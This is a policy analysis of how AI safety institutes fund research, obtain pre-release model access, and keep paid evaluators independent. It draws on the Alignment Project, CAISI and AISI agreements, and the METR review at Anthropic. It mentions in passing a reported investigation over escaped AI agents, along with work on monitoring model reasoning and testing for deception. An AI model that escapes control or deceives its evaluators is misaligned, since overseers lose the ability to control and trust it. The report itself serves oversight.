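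The systemic grants were for about a year and were under way by mid-2025, so most of that work should now be finished. Each Alignment Project team must submit a final report, and the project's staff check whether the team has delivered what it agreed. This checks individual grantees, but evaluating the whole programme would require someone independent to find out what the money changed. The 41 applicants who reached the second stage without winning would make a useful comparison group. If most of them did their proposed research with other money, counting publications would overstate what the grants achieved.

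### The second round

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February 2026, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. A month later, the institute's *Our priority research areas* still gave summer 2026 as the expected date. By August, the institute had changed its website to say, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

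One possible explanation is that the institute had lost some of the people who ran the first round. In June 2026 Irving and two other members of its alignment team announced that they were founding Resolution, a non-profit research organisation based mainly in Berkeley, and that more colleagues would join them. The programme relies on in-house sponsors, so it is difficult to repeat when they leave. The timing fits, but neither the founders nor the institute has linked the departures to the second round.

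The institute may also have run out of grant money. If it had awarded the full £27 million, it needed new contributions before it could invite more applications. The government has since promised the institute £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). That could pay for grants, but the article mentions no new round.

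Whatever the cause, researchers who had prepared for a summer deadline lost that chance at short notice. A university team that might move into a new field needs to know there will be money after the first six months.

### Canada's use of an outside funder

Canada delegates the running of grants to CIFAR, the research organisation that manages one of the two streams of its AI safety institute. CIFAR's programme is worth C$27 million, just over half of the institute's five-year budget, according to *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025). The expected results of the federal agreement with CIFAR, listed in the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, include knowledge for policymakers and the training and retention of skilled people.

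CIFAR first awarded ten one-year grants of C$100,000, each of which could support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). In all of 2025, it awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). If the first ten are among those 12, the other two projects received an average of about C$700,000.

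Canada has tried harder than Britain's Alignment Project to bring in people early in their careers. A year is long enough for a new postdoctoral researcher to learn the subject and produce something, which would be hard in four to six months. CIFAR has also looked for newcomers from other disciplines, asking in *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. It has since announced eight projects on AI's effects on society, on subjects including Indigenous peoples' control over their data and the certification of AI for professional roles.

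The two countries' programmes overlap. CIFAR put C$1 million into the Alignment Project for four Canadian projects, which can each receive up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This widened CIFAR's range, because its programme had started with known and emerging risks and not the possibility that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. It also let Canada use the Alignment Project's selection process instead of building its own.

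### Whether an institute should fund research at all

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's AI Security Institute should avoid becoming a research funder. They consider its technical staff its most critical asset and want it to focus on work where it adds something unique. They make the point in a single sentence and do not estimate how much staff time grants take or discuss the programmes the institute has already run.

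Selecting and overseeing the projects would take roughly 435 working days, or two staff-years. This assumes half an hour to read each of 800 expressions of interest, two days of a sponsor's time for each of 101 shortlisted proposals, and half a day a month for six months on each of 60 funded projects. At the £200,000 per specialist in the earlier cost example, this work would cost £400,000, or 1.5 per cent of the £27 million.

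Two staff-years is also a small part of the time of more than 100 technical staff, but only people who understand alignment can do this work. If the institute had ten such people, the grants would take up a fifth of their time. The objection is therefore much stronger for a specialised team than for the whole institute, and stronger still after that team has lost its leaders.

However, very few organisations were funding this research. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the year before the Alignment Project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The Alignment Project's £27 million is about three times as much, or $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The institute also persuaded other governments, charities and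 companies to contribute, which a private foundation might have found harder.

Grants can also make the institute a better buyer. Its staff read 800 proposals and learned who was working on what and which ideas serious researchers no longer believed in. Some grantees may later bid for contracts, which would help especially in fields like biology where the institute has received few bids.

Irving and his co-founders at Resolution raise a different problem with grant programmes. They believe that progress in alignment will come from combining ideas from several fields, and that this happens fastest when researchers work in one organisation and talk regularly. If superintelligent AI is a few years away and separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, they will have very few chances to learn from one another. A programme that funds 60 separate teams has this problem unless somebody brings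 the teams together.

Resolution plans to hire mainly experienced researchers, and its founders admit that this could reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. They also say that a shortage of experienced researchers already limits how much money funders can usefully spend. Grants are one of the few ways to pay for newcomers to gain that experience.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to influence what other people fund. They suggest that it develop a research agenda on one or more neglected subjects with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public body that funds ambitious research, and help decide the priorities. The systemic grants already worked in a similar way, since the research councils organised the reviews and the institute's staff joined at the end. This arrangement seems better for most subjects, because research councils have long experience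 of checking budgets and finding reviewers. The institute's own specialists are worth using as sponsors when they know something that applicants cannot easily find out elsewhere, such as how the newest models behave in unpublished tests.

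## Agreements with AI companies, non-profits and other agencies

An institute can pay for test questions and research, but without legal powers like the EU AI Office's, it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees to share it.

Besides the model, a developer can share unpublished information, such as its own test results or the design of its safeguards. It can also supply computing power. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tasks 20 times each, and every run uses 500,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. If the developer does not charge for these tests, the institute saves $100,000 at a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens.

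In return, developers get free testing from people who may know more about spies and criminals than the developers do. According to NIST, CAISI and AISI together found security problems in systems made by OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies then made improvements.

### How an MOU differs from a CRADA

Most of these arrangements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs). Some are cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which fall under a US law on sharing federal technology. The table shows how the two usually differ.

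| | MOU | CRADA |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Usually none that a court would enforce | Binding, though either side can often leave after giving notice |
| Money | Each side pays its own costs | The partner may pay the laboratory, but the laboratory may not pay the partner |
| Ownership | Usually each side keeps what it makes, or they decide later | The partner can keep its own inventions and gets the option of a licence to the laboratory's; the government can use both |
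| Confidentiality | Often needs a separate binding agreement | The law protects the partner's trade secrets, and the laboratory can keep some results confidential for up to five years |

Although a CRADA is legally binding, it protects an institute's access to a model less than one might expect. If a company promises a model for three weeks and takes it back after one, an institute with only an MOU can do no more than complain. A CRADA might allow it to sue, but the company would be selling the model long before a court ruled. A binding contract is more useful for settling who owns a new testing method and who may publish the results.

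Companies also have some protection without a CRADA. It is a crime for American officials to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, no matter what kind of agreement gave them access to the secrets.

### What developers have agreed to

The American centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first access agreements in August 2024. These were memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, and covered major new models before and after release. According to NIST, the centre also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British institute.

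In May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that the centre had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships, to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The new agreements cover:

- tests before a model's release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research
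- abilities and risks that matter to national security
- work in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of government.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were not yet public. That is about two a month since the first agreements, which is a lot for a small centre.

The announcement does not set out what a company may withhold. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so presumably they sometimes do not. Safeguards can greatly lower a model's test score. Suppose a model with its normal safeguards refuses 60 of 100 dangerous questions and correctly answers 30 of the other 40. Its score is 30 per cent, but without safeguards it might score from 30 to 90 per cent. CAISI could try to get round the refusals, but that takes time it may not have before release.

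Agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that in June 2026 the White House was still pressing Meta to submit its models for review.

AISI has used an MOU for research as well as testing. In December 2025, AISI and Google DeepMind announced an agreement under which the company would share models, data and ideas. They planned to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, how AI affects people's emotional wellbeing and how it might affect the economy. The company's help matters for the work on monitoring because developers often hide a model's full reasoning from ordinary users.

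CAISI also helps other agencies. In March 2026 it signed an MOU with the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the centre will help GSA and other agencies test how well these systems perform in real work and how secure they are. An agency that buys AI to process benefit claims, for example, could use CAISI's methods without hiring its own measurement specialists.

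### Testing a model without seeing it

An evaluator and a developer may each have something they don't want the other to see. Suppose an institute has 500 secret questions about viruses and doesn't want the developer to train on them. If the developer sends the institute the model's weights instead of receiving the questions, it has to trust the institute to protect the weights from theft.

CAISI is working with OpenMined to study ways around this problem. OpenMined makes open-source software for computing on data that its owner cannot share. They signed a CRADA in March 2026. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) names one of OpenMined's tools, PySyft, but does not specify which techniques CAISI and OpenMined will test.

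PySyft's usual method protects a dataset. The owner gives a researcher a fake dataset with the same structure as the real one, and the researcher uses it to write analysis code. The owner checks the code, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. An employer could use this method to let CAISI measure whether AI makes its staff more productive, without handing over staff records. NIST mentions productivity among the things it hopes to measure better. The method protects secret test questions less well, because the owner would see any questions in the code.

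A secure enclave can protect both sides. It is a part of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted, so that even the owner of the machine should not be able to read them. An evaluation could work as follows:

1. The institute and the developer agree on the testing software and inspect it.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and both sides check that it matches.
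3. The institute sends its encrypted questions to the enclave and the developer sends its encrypted model.
4. The software runs the test, and only the score comes out.

Another method relies on mathematics rather than special chips. Each side splits its secret numbers into random-looking pieces and gives the other side some of the pieces. Suppose the institute's number is 30, the developer's is 45, and they want the sum. They count from 0 to 99, then start again at 0.

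The institute picks 82 at random, keeps it and sends the developer 48, because 82 + 48 = 130, which counts as 30. The developer picks 17, keeps it and sends the institute 28, because 17 + 28 = 45. The institute adds 82 and 28 to get 110, which counts as 10. The developer adds 48 and 17 to get 65. They reveal these totals and add them to get 75, which is the sum of 30 and 45, although neither sent its number to the other.

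The example also shows a weakness, since either side can subtract its own number from 75 to find the other's. No method of this kind can hide what can be worked out from the result. The developer would learn very little from one score for 500 questions, but much more from a separate score for every question. The method is also slow for large AI models, because they multiply enormous quantities of numbers, and the two sides have to exchange more messages to multiply split numbers.

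Enclaves are faster, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to read data that was supposed to be safe inside them. The largest models also run on many chips at once, all of which would need protection. Elicitation is also hard if the evaluator sees only a score, because a good evaluator reads the model's answers, works out why it failed and tries something else. If the answers are released too, the developer and the institute have to agree on who may read them.

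The institute also needs to know that the developer put the right model into the enclave. A fingerprint of the weights could show this, but only if someone compares it with the model the developer later releases.

The CRADA is for research, so CAISI may not yet be able to test a leading model in this way. If the research succeeds, developers will have one less good reason to refuse access, but they will still be free to refuse.

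### Executive Order 14409 and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that created a second way for the government to get early access to AI models. He had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because it gave the government longer to review models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

The order covers hacking but not biological weapons or the other risks that CAISI studies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the text of the order, gives the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, who uses classified tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it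 to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer select together.

The period in the order ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The United States therefore gets access before any foreign institute, even one that counts as a trusted partner. News reports often inaccurately describe the period as 30 days before public release.

The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence or approval for new models, but *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) warned that companies might come to feel that they had to comply. The government also had other ways to press them. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company on their security before they became available again. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release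 AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes this case and later government reviews of models from OpenAI and Google. A developer that knows about the Anthropic case may not regard a government request as entirely optional.

Outside evaluators have no role in deciding which models the order covers. The government may share its assessments with researchers "as appropriate", but this does not give them a role in testing. The trusted partners are meant to use the models, especially to protect critical infrastructure. Even NIST is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult, although CAISI is supposed to be the industry's main contact in government for testing.

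The order does offer outsiders work on software security. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join a clearinghouse that finds and fixes software flaws. Officials must also look for existing grant money for people developing better ways to find such flaws with AI.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to judge whether a model meets it, because nobody outside the agency has both the authority and the evidence to catch its mistakes. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which are private or university bodies that work mainly for the government. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Officials would still make the final decision.

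This seems a practical way to use outside experts on classified work, though a second assessment would take up part of a 30-day review. The centres would also depend on the Defense Department for much of their income while checking a defence agency, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

By the 1 August deadline, the White House had finished its framework for carrying out the order, but it did not publish the framework. Officials briefed a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia on 4 August, and the companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Companies that were not invited could not find out what they would be joining. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important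 technology.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the briefing, reported leaked details that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models. The government can test an open-weight model once it is public, but by then people have downloaded it and the developer cannot take it back.

Five weeks later, companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review their models or exactly which models the framework covered, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Nothing public gives outside evaluators a role in the framework. The secrecy also makes it hard for them to offer help, because they do not know what the tests measure or what the government lacks.

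### How Britain lost access and got it back

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of its newest model with looser safeguards for vetted users in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It did not give AISI the model beforehand. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

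METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested the model, so a private evaluator had access that a friendly government's institute did not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that METR's findings agreed with the company's own view of how much the model could speed up AI research.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg.

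A senior American official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. This makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking could do damage if it leaked before defenders had prepared. But the British institute's staff were among the people best able to find dangerous faults in these models, and they had already done so with CAISI.

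On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) said American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House.

The interruption lasted 17 days, counting from the first report of the request to the report of its reversal. The gap in AISI's access was probably longer. AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and it is not clear when the institute next received a model after sharing was permitted.

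Three major models came out on a single day in September, so even a short break can matter. AISI could still have tested the public versions, as any customer could, but only with the normal safeguards in place and too late to warn the developers before release.

The companies had been sharing models with AISI for years, and there is no sign that they wanted to stop. The American government asked them to, and Anthropic appears to have agreed. An MOU between AISI and a developer cannot prevent this, because the American government is not a party to it. A binding contract might not have prevented it either, because if the American government had used export controls instead of a request, the company could hardly have broken American law to honour a contract with AISI.

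Britain could have reduced this risk by making an agreement with the American government itself, for example that both institutes would receive new models on the same day. A later administration could abandon that agreement too, but it would have to break the government's promise rather than quietly ask companies to wait.

### Whether voluntary access is good enough

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that AISI and CAISI were testing unreleased models long before the EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026. An institute with a standing agreement can start testing as soon as a model is ready, while the AI Office must first consult the AI Board and may face objections to its experts.

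Developers may also be more open with testers who cannot fine them. An engineer who suspects that a safeguard is weak can tell AISI and ask for help, but might want to call a lawyer before telling a regulator. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, which suggests that at least the companies that have chosen to cooperate are this open.

The main objection is that a developer can refuse when a test would be most useful. A company that is behind schedule and worried about the results has a much stronger reason to withhold its model, or send it too late for a full test, than one that thinks its model is safe. The models that institutes test may therefore look safer than models in general. Institutes also have a reason to keep their criticism mild, because a company they embarrass may not send them its next model.

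A legal power would give developers a stronger reason to grant access, but it would not guarantee it. If the American government told a developer not to share a model with the EU AI Office, the company would have to choose between a European fine and a dispute with the American government. Europe could also keep the model off its market, which would be a serious threat to a company with many European customers. Britain has a smaller market, so the same threat from Britain would be weaker.

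The two approaches can be combined. A government could give its institute the power to demand access, which the institute would use only when a developer refused to cooperate. Most testing would still happen by agreement, and engineers could keep talking to testers informally, as long as another body decided on penalties. With this power, AISI would have had a legal claim to Mythos 5.1 in September, though it might still have needed Washington's consent to get the model on time.

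## Keeping paid evaluators and funded researchers independent

Developers decide who may test their unreleased models, which gives them some power over the evaluators that governments also rely on. An evaluator may want to test a company's next model, sell it other services or hire its engineers. Each of these gives the evaluator a reason to judge the company leniently, which is a conflict of interest even if the evaluator never does so. Lenient testing is hard to spot from a score alone, so an institute has to deal with conflicts before it knows that they have caused harm.

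Suppose an evaluator earns £400,000 a year from an institute and £2 million from a developer. If a harsh report raised the chance of losing the developer's business by ten percentage points, it would cost the evaluator £200,000 a year on average, half of what the institute pays. The evaluator also has a reason to be honest, since it could lose all its government work if officials caught it flattering a client, but that reason is weaker if officials are unlikely to notice.

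### Who else the evaluators work for

SecureBio has the clearest overlap between government and company work. It has worked on biological tests for both CAISI and the EU AI Office, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names it as one of the company's evaluators. It may therefore write secret questions that a regulator will use to test a company's models, while also testing that company's models itself. Under the Commission's rules for appointed experts, SecureBio might have to stay out of a formal evaluation of Anthropic.

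Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, has been in a similar position. AISI hired it twice in 2024 for work on hacking and safeguards, and OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes hacking tests that Irregular ran on OpenAI's models.

METR works with even more of the field. Its website lists past assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also belongs to a NIST consortium, receives money from AISI, and has a paid contract to help the EU AI Office with methods for assessing loss-of-control risks. Since October 2026, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If the Commission opens its reported investigation of Anthropic over escaped AI agents, METR could be advising the regulator on methods while METR staff work at the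 company. It is unclear whether METR has any part in the Commission's inquiries.

| Evaluator | Work with developers | Work with governments | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon | AISI, EU AI Office, NIST consortium | Donations, AISI and the AI Office; free computing but no money from developers |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | CAISI, EU AI Office | Government contracts; terms with Anthropic unclear |
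| Irregular | OpenAI | AISI | Government contracts; terms with OpenAI unclear |
| Apollo Research | Contracts to evaluate models | Unclear | Usually market-rate fees from those it works for |

METR and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, have opposite policies on charging AI companies. METR takes no payment from these companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It can afford this because of its donors. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should charge a fair market price, as auditors in established industries do. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the result, and any grant or investment from an organisation it evaluates. It also bars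 staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest.

Apollo's policy would be easier for other evaluators to copy, since few could raise $71 million. But Apollo's income depends on clients who can go elsewhere. METR has no such clients, but it still needs the companies to give it access, and it uses large amounts of free computing from them.

An evaluator that serves several governments may also pass the same mistake on to all of them. Suppose two institutes each have a 20 per cent chance of missing a dangerous ability. If they work independently, both will miss it only 4 per cent of the time. If both use the same evaluator's method and the fault lies in that method, both could miss it 20 per cent of the time, and each would take the other's result as confirmation.

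An evaluator with many clients also has to keep each client's secrets from the others. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved know about a developer's unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This reduces the risk of leaks, but the organisation as a whole still has an interest in keeping every client.

### Rule-writers, relatives and former colleagues

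The Technopolis Group and METR may both be slow to see faults in rules they helped develop. Technopolis helped prepare the EU's Code of Practice before it won a contract to produce tools for checking compliance. METR helped propose the safety policies that most major developers have since adopted, according to METR's *Careers*, and it now reviews reports that Anthropic writes under one of those policies.

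Personal ties are harder to trace. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI's agents is married to Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR, which took part in the investigation, says he joined after it ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR.

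Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw. That may be right, but those rules developed in a profession with many thousands of qualified people. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that their research community has always been small, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to judging what models can do.

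### Company money in the Alignment Project

The problem is milder with grants, because a grantee studies a general question and does not judge a funder's product. But the answer can still matter to the funder. If a grantee found that a popular way of training models could never be made safe, the companies that use it would have to change their methods or explain why they had not.

OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services support AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total and enough for 12 projects of average size. OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant does not influence the existing selection process and only increases the number of approved projects the fund can afford. Renaissance Philanthropy, another backer, helps administer the grant.

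AISI's researchers and outside reviewers did most of the selecting, but individual funders could also score proposals by their own criteria. OpenAI's statement is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since a funder could score proposals without changing the process. It is unclear whether OpenAI scored any.

The dates offer some support for OpenAI's account. AISI had planned to choose the winners about three months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution. But OpenAI may have agreed to contribute well before the announcement.

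AISI could settle most of the question by publishing, without applicants' names, the following records:

- the ranking of the 101 shortlisted proposals before OpenAI joined, and the final list of winners
- any scores that funders gave, and the criteria they used
- which funder's money went to which project
- who withdrew from which decisions because of a conflict.

If the winners follow the reviewers' ranking down to the point where the money ran out, OpenAI's statement holds. If some projects won funding ahead of higher-ranked ones, and a company funder had scored those projects highly, somebody should explain why.

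Outsiders would learn much less by comparing the subjects of winning and losing proposals. The success rate among the 101 shortlisted proposals was 59 per cent. If 20 of them could have embarrassed a company funder, the standard error of the difference between their success rate and that of the other 81 would be about 12 percentage points, so even a 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The advisory board has company ties too. The AI Security Institute says the board's members guide the project's direction and research focus. They include Sydney Levine, whom the UK government lists as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, whom it lists only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Kolter had joined its board of directors, and he also co-founded Gray Swan, one of the institute's contractors. There is no sign that either adviser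 steered money towards anyone, but applicants reading the government's list would not learn that Kolter had joined the board of OpenAI, which later gave £5.6 million.

AISI's own independence matters at least as much as its grantees'. It tests OpenAI's models, and it needs contributors to run another round of grants. A critical report on a model could make the next contribution harder to get. AISI could reduce this risk by letting a research council raise and hold company money, so that its testers never have to ask developers for funds.

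### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides the best controlled evidence on who should choose and pay an evaluator. It reports a two-year randomised trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required some plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

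The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly placed about half in a treatment group and left the others under the old system. The treatment changed several things at once:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
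3. Engineers from independent colleges returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements, which the trial called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The old system had largely failed. In the control group, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, a pattern that honest mistakes would not produce.

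Auditors in the treatment group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Auditors who worked in both groups during the trial reported more truthfully at the treatment plants. This is strong evidence that the old arrangement caused the false reports, since incompetent or dishonest auditors would have reported falsely in both groups.

Emissions also fell at plants in the treatment group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was modest compared with the differences between plants, and most of the drop came from the dirtiest ones. The regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants risked the largest penalties if auditors reported accurately.

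AI institutes already follow part of this design. When AISI or CAISI buys an evaluation, the government chooses and pays the evaluator, so the trial's design would change less for institutes than for developers who hire their own evaluators. But an institute's contractor may still hope for work from the developer, and no institute in Britain, the United States or the EU appears to assign evaluators at random.

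The Gujarat results may not carry over fully to AI evaluation. An engineer can check a reading by measuring the same chimney again, but two honest teams can get very different scores from the same AI model because one is better at elicitation. Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign at random, while AISI has had few bidders in chemistry and biology. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power, so better reports might improve their advice without changing what developers do. Finally, the trial tested its changes together, so it doesn't show how well random assignment would work without central payment and back-checks.

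The finding about auditors who worked in both groups is the most useful for a small field, because it suggests that an institute can get more honest work from the evaluators it already has by changing who picks and pays them.

### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

METR took no payment for its autumn 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, so the study avoided the fee problem that the Gujarat trial removed. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study for more than eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access as unprecedented. The access included data on training, computing power and the test scores of internal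 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 per cent.

The limit on METR's independence was in what it could publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and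 could not discuss.

The missing evidence matters because the public evidence is consistent with a wide range of results. METR's main analysis of test scores gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, but other analyses give anything from 1.1, which is hardly any change, to 2.9. Readers have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

Even a parliamentary committee has been unable to check METR's report on AI research and development at Anthropic. On 27 November the chair of the Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic about the report. A week later, the company's head of UK and Ireland replied that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted version or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work.

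None of this suggests that METR was lenient with Anthropic. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how the private evidence helped. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, but in the private version of the same report, which METR could read, it considered it plausible that AI had more than doubled that speed.

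In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access a few months later, so the criticism did not end their relationship.

METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of four developers, that keeping good relations with the companies had affected its process and its choice of which redactions to contest. The companies' control over future access therefore influenced what the public got to read, though this is not evidence that METR changed its conclusions.

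In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues against relying on evaluators' private judgement at all. She points out that methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI aren't yet settled, whereas an accountant can privately check a company's books against agreed standards and report that they pass. Researchers can't develop such standards for AI without seeing and disputing the evidence.

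### Safeguards and their cost

**Declarations of interest** are the cheapest safeguard. An institute asks evaluators to list their clients, funders, investments and personal ties, and publishes the answers. DSIT could add a line about an evaluator's work for AI developers to its contract notices at almost no cost.

Conflict-of-interest declarations have to cover enough kinds of ties. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has written an independence standard, AEF-1, to which METR contributed. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors' stakes in AI companies go undisclosed. Pending job offers seem the most important omission, because AI companies pay very well and an evaluator may be negotiating with one during the test.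 Declarations reveal conflicts but don't remove them, so if every bidder declares ties to the same developer, the institute still has to choose one of them.

**Client limits** go further by barring an evaluator from testing a company it has recently worked for. Suppose a field has four qualified evaluators and four major developers, with work spread evenly among them. If each evaluator has worked for two of the developers in the past year, the rule removes two evaluators from every test. If each has worked for three, only one evaluator is left for each test, and it faces no competition on price. An institute could apply a strict limit to grading and interpretation, where bias would do the most harm, and a looser one to writing questions, which its own staff can review.

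**Cooling-off periods** bar people from testing a former employer, or from joining a company they have just tested, for a set time. They are a problem in AI because recent experience inside a developer is what makes a person good at elicitation, and after a year away, much of what an engineer knew about a company's models may be out of date. Barring staff from leaving to join a developer would also make recruitment harder, unless the institute paid them while they waited. At the £200,000 a year in the earlier cost example, six months' pay would be £100,000 per person. A narrower rule would let former employees take part in tests of their old company but not lead them or sign off the result.

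**Rotation** means changing the evaluator after a fixed number of contracts, so that it doesn't grow too close to a developer or to the institute's own staff. The replacement has to learn the work, which adds £90,000 if it takes two people 30 days each at £1,500 a day. In a field with only two suppliers, the work just alternates between them, and each may avoid criticising the other's methods.

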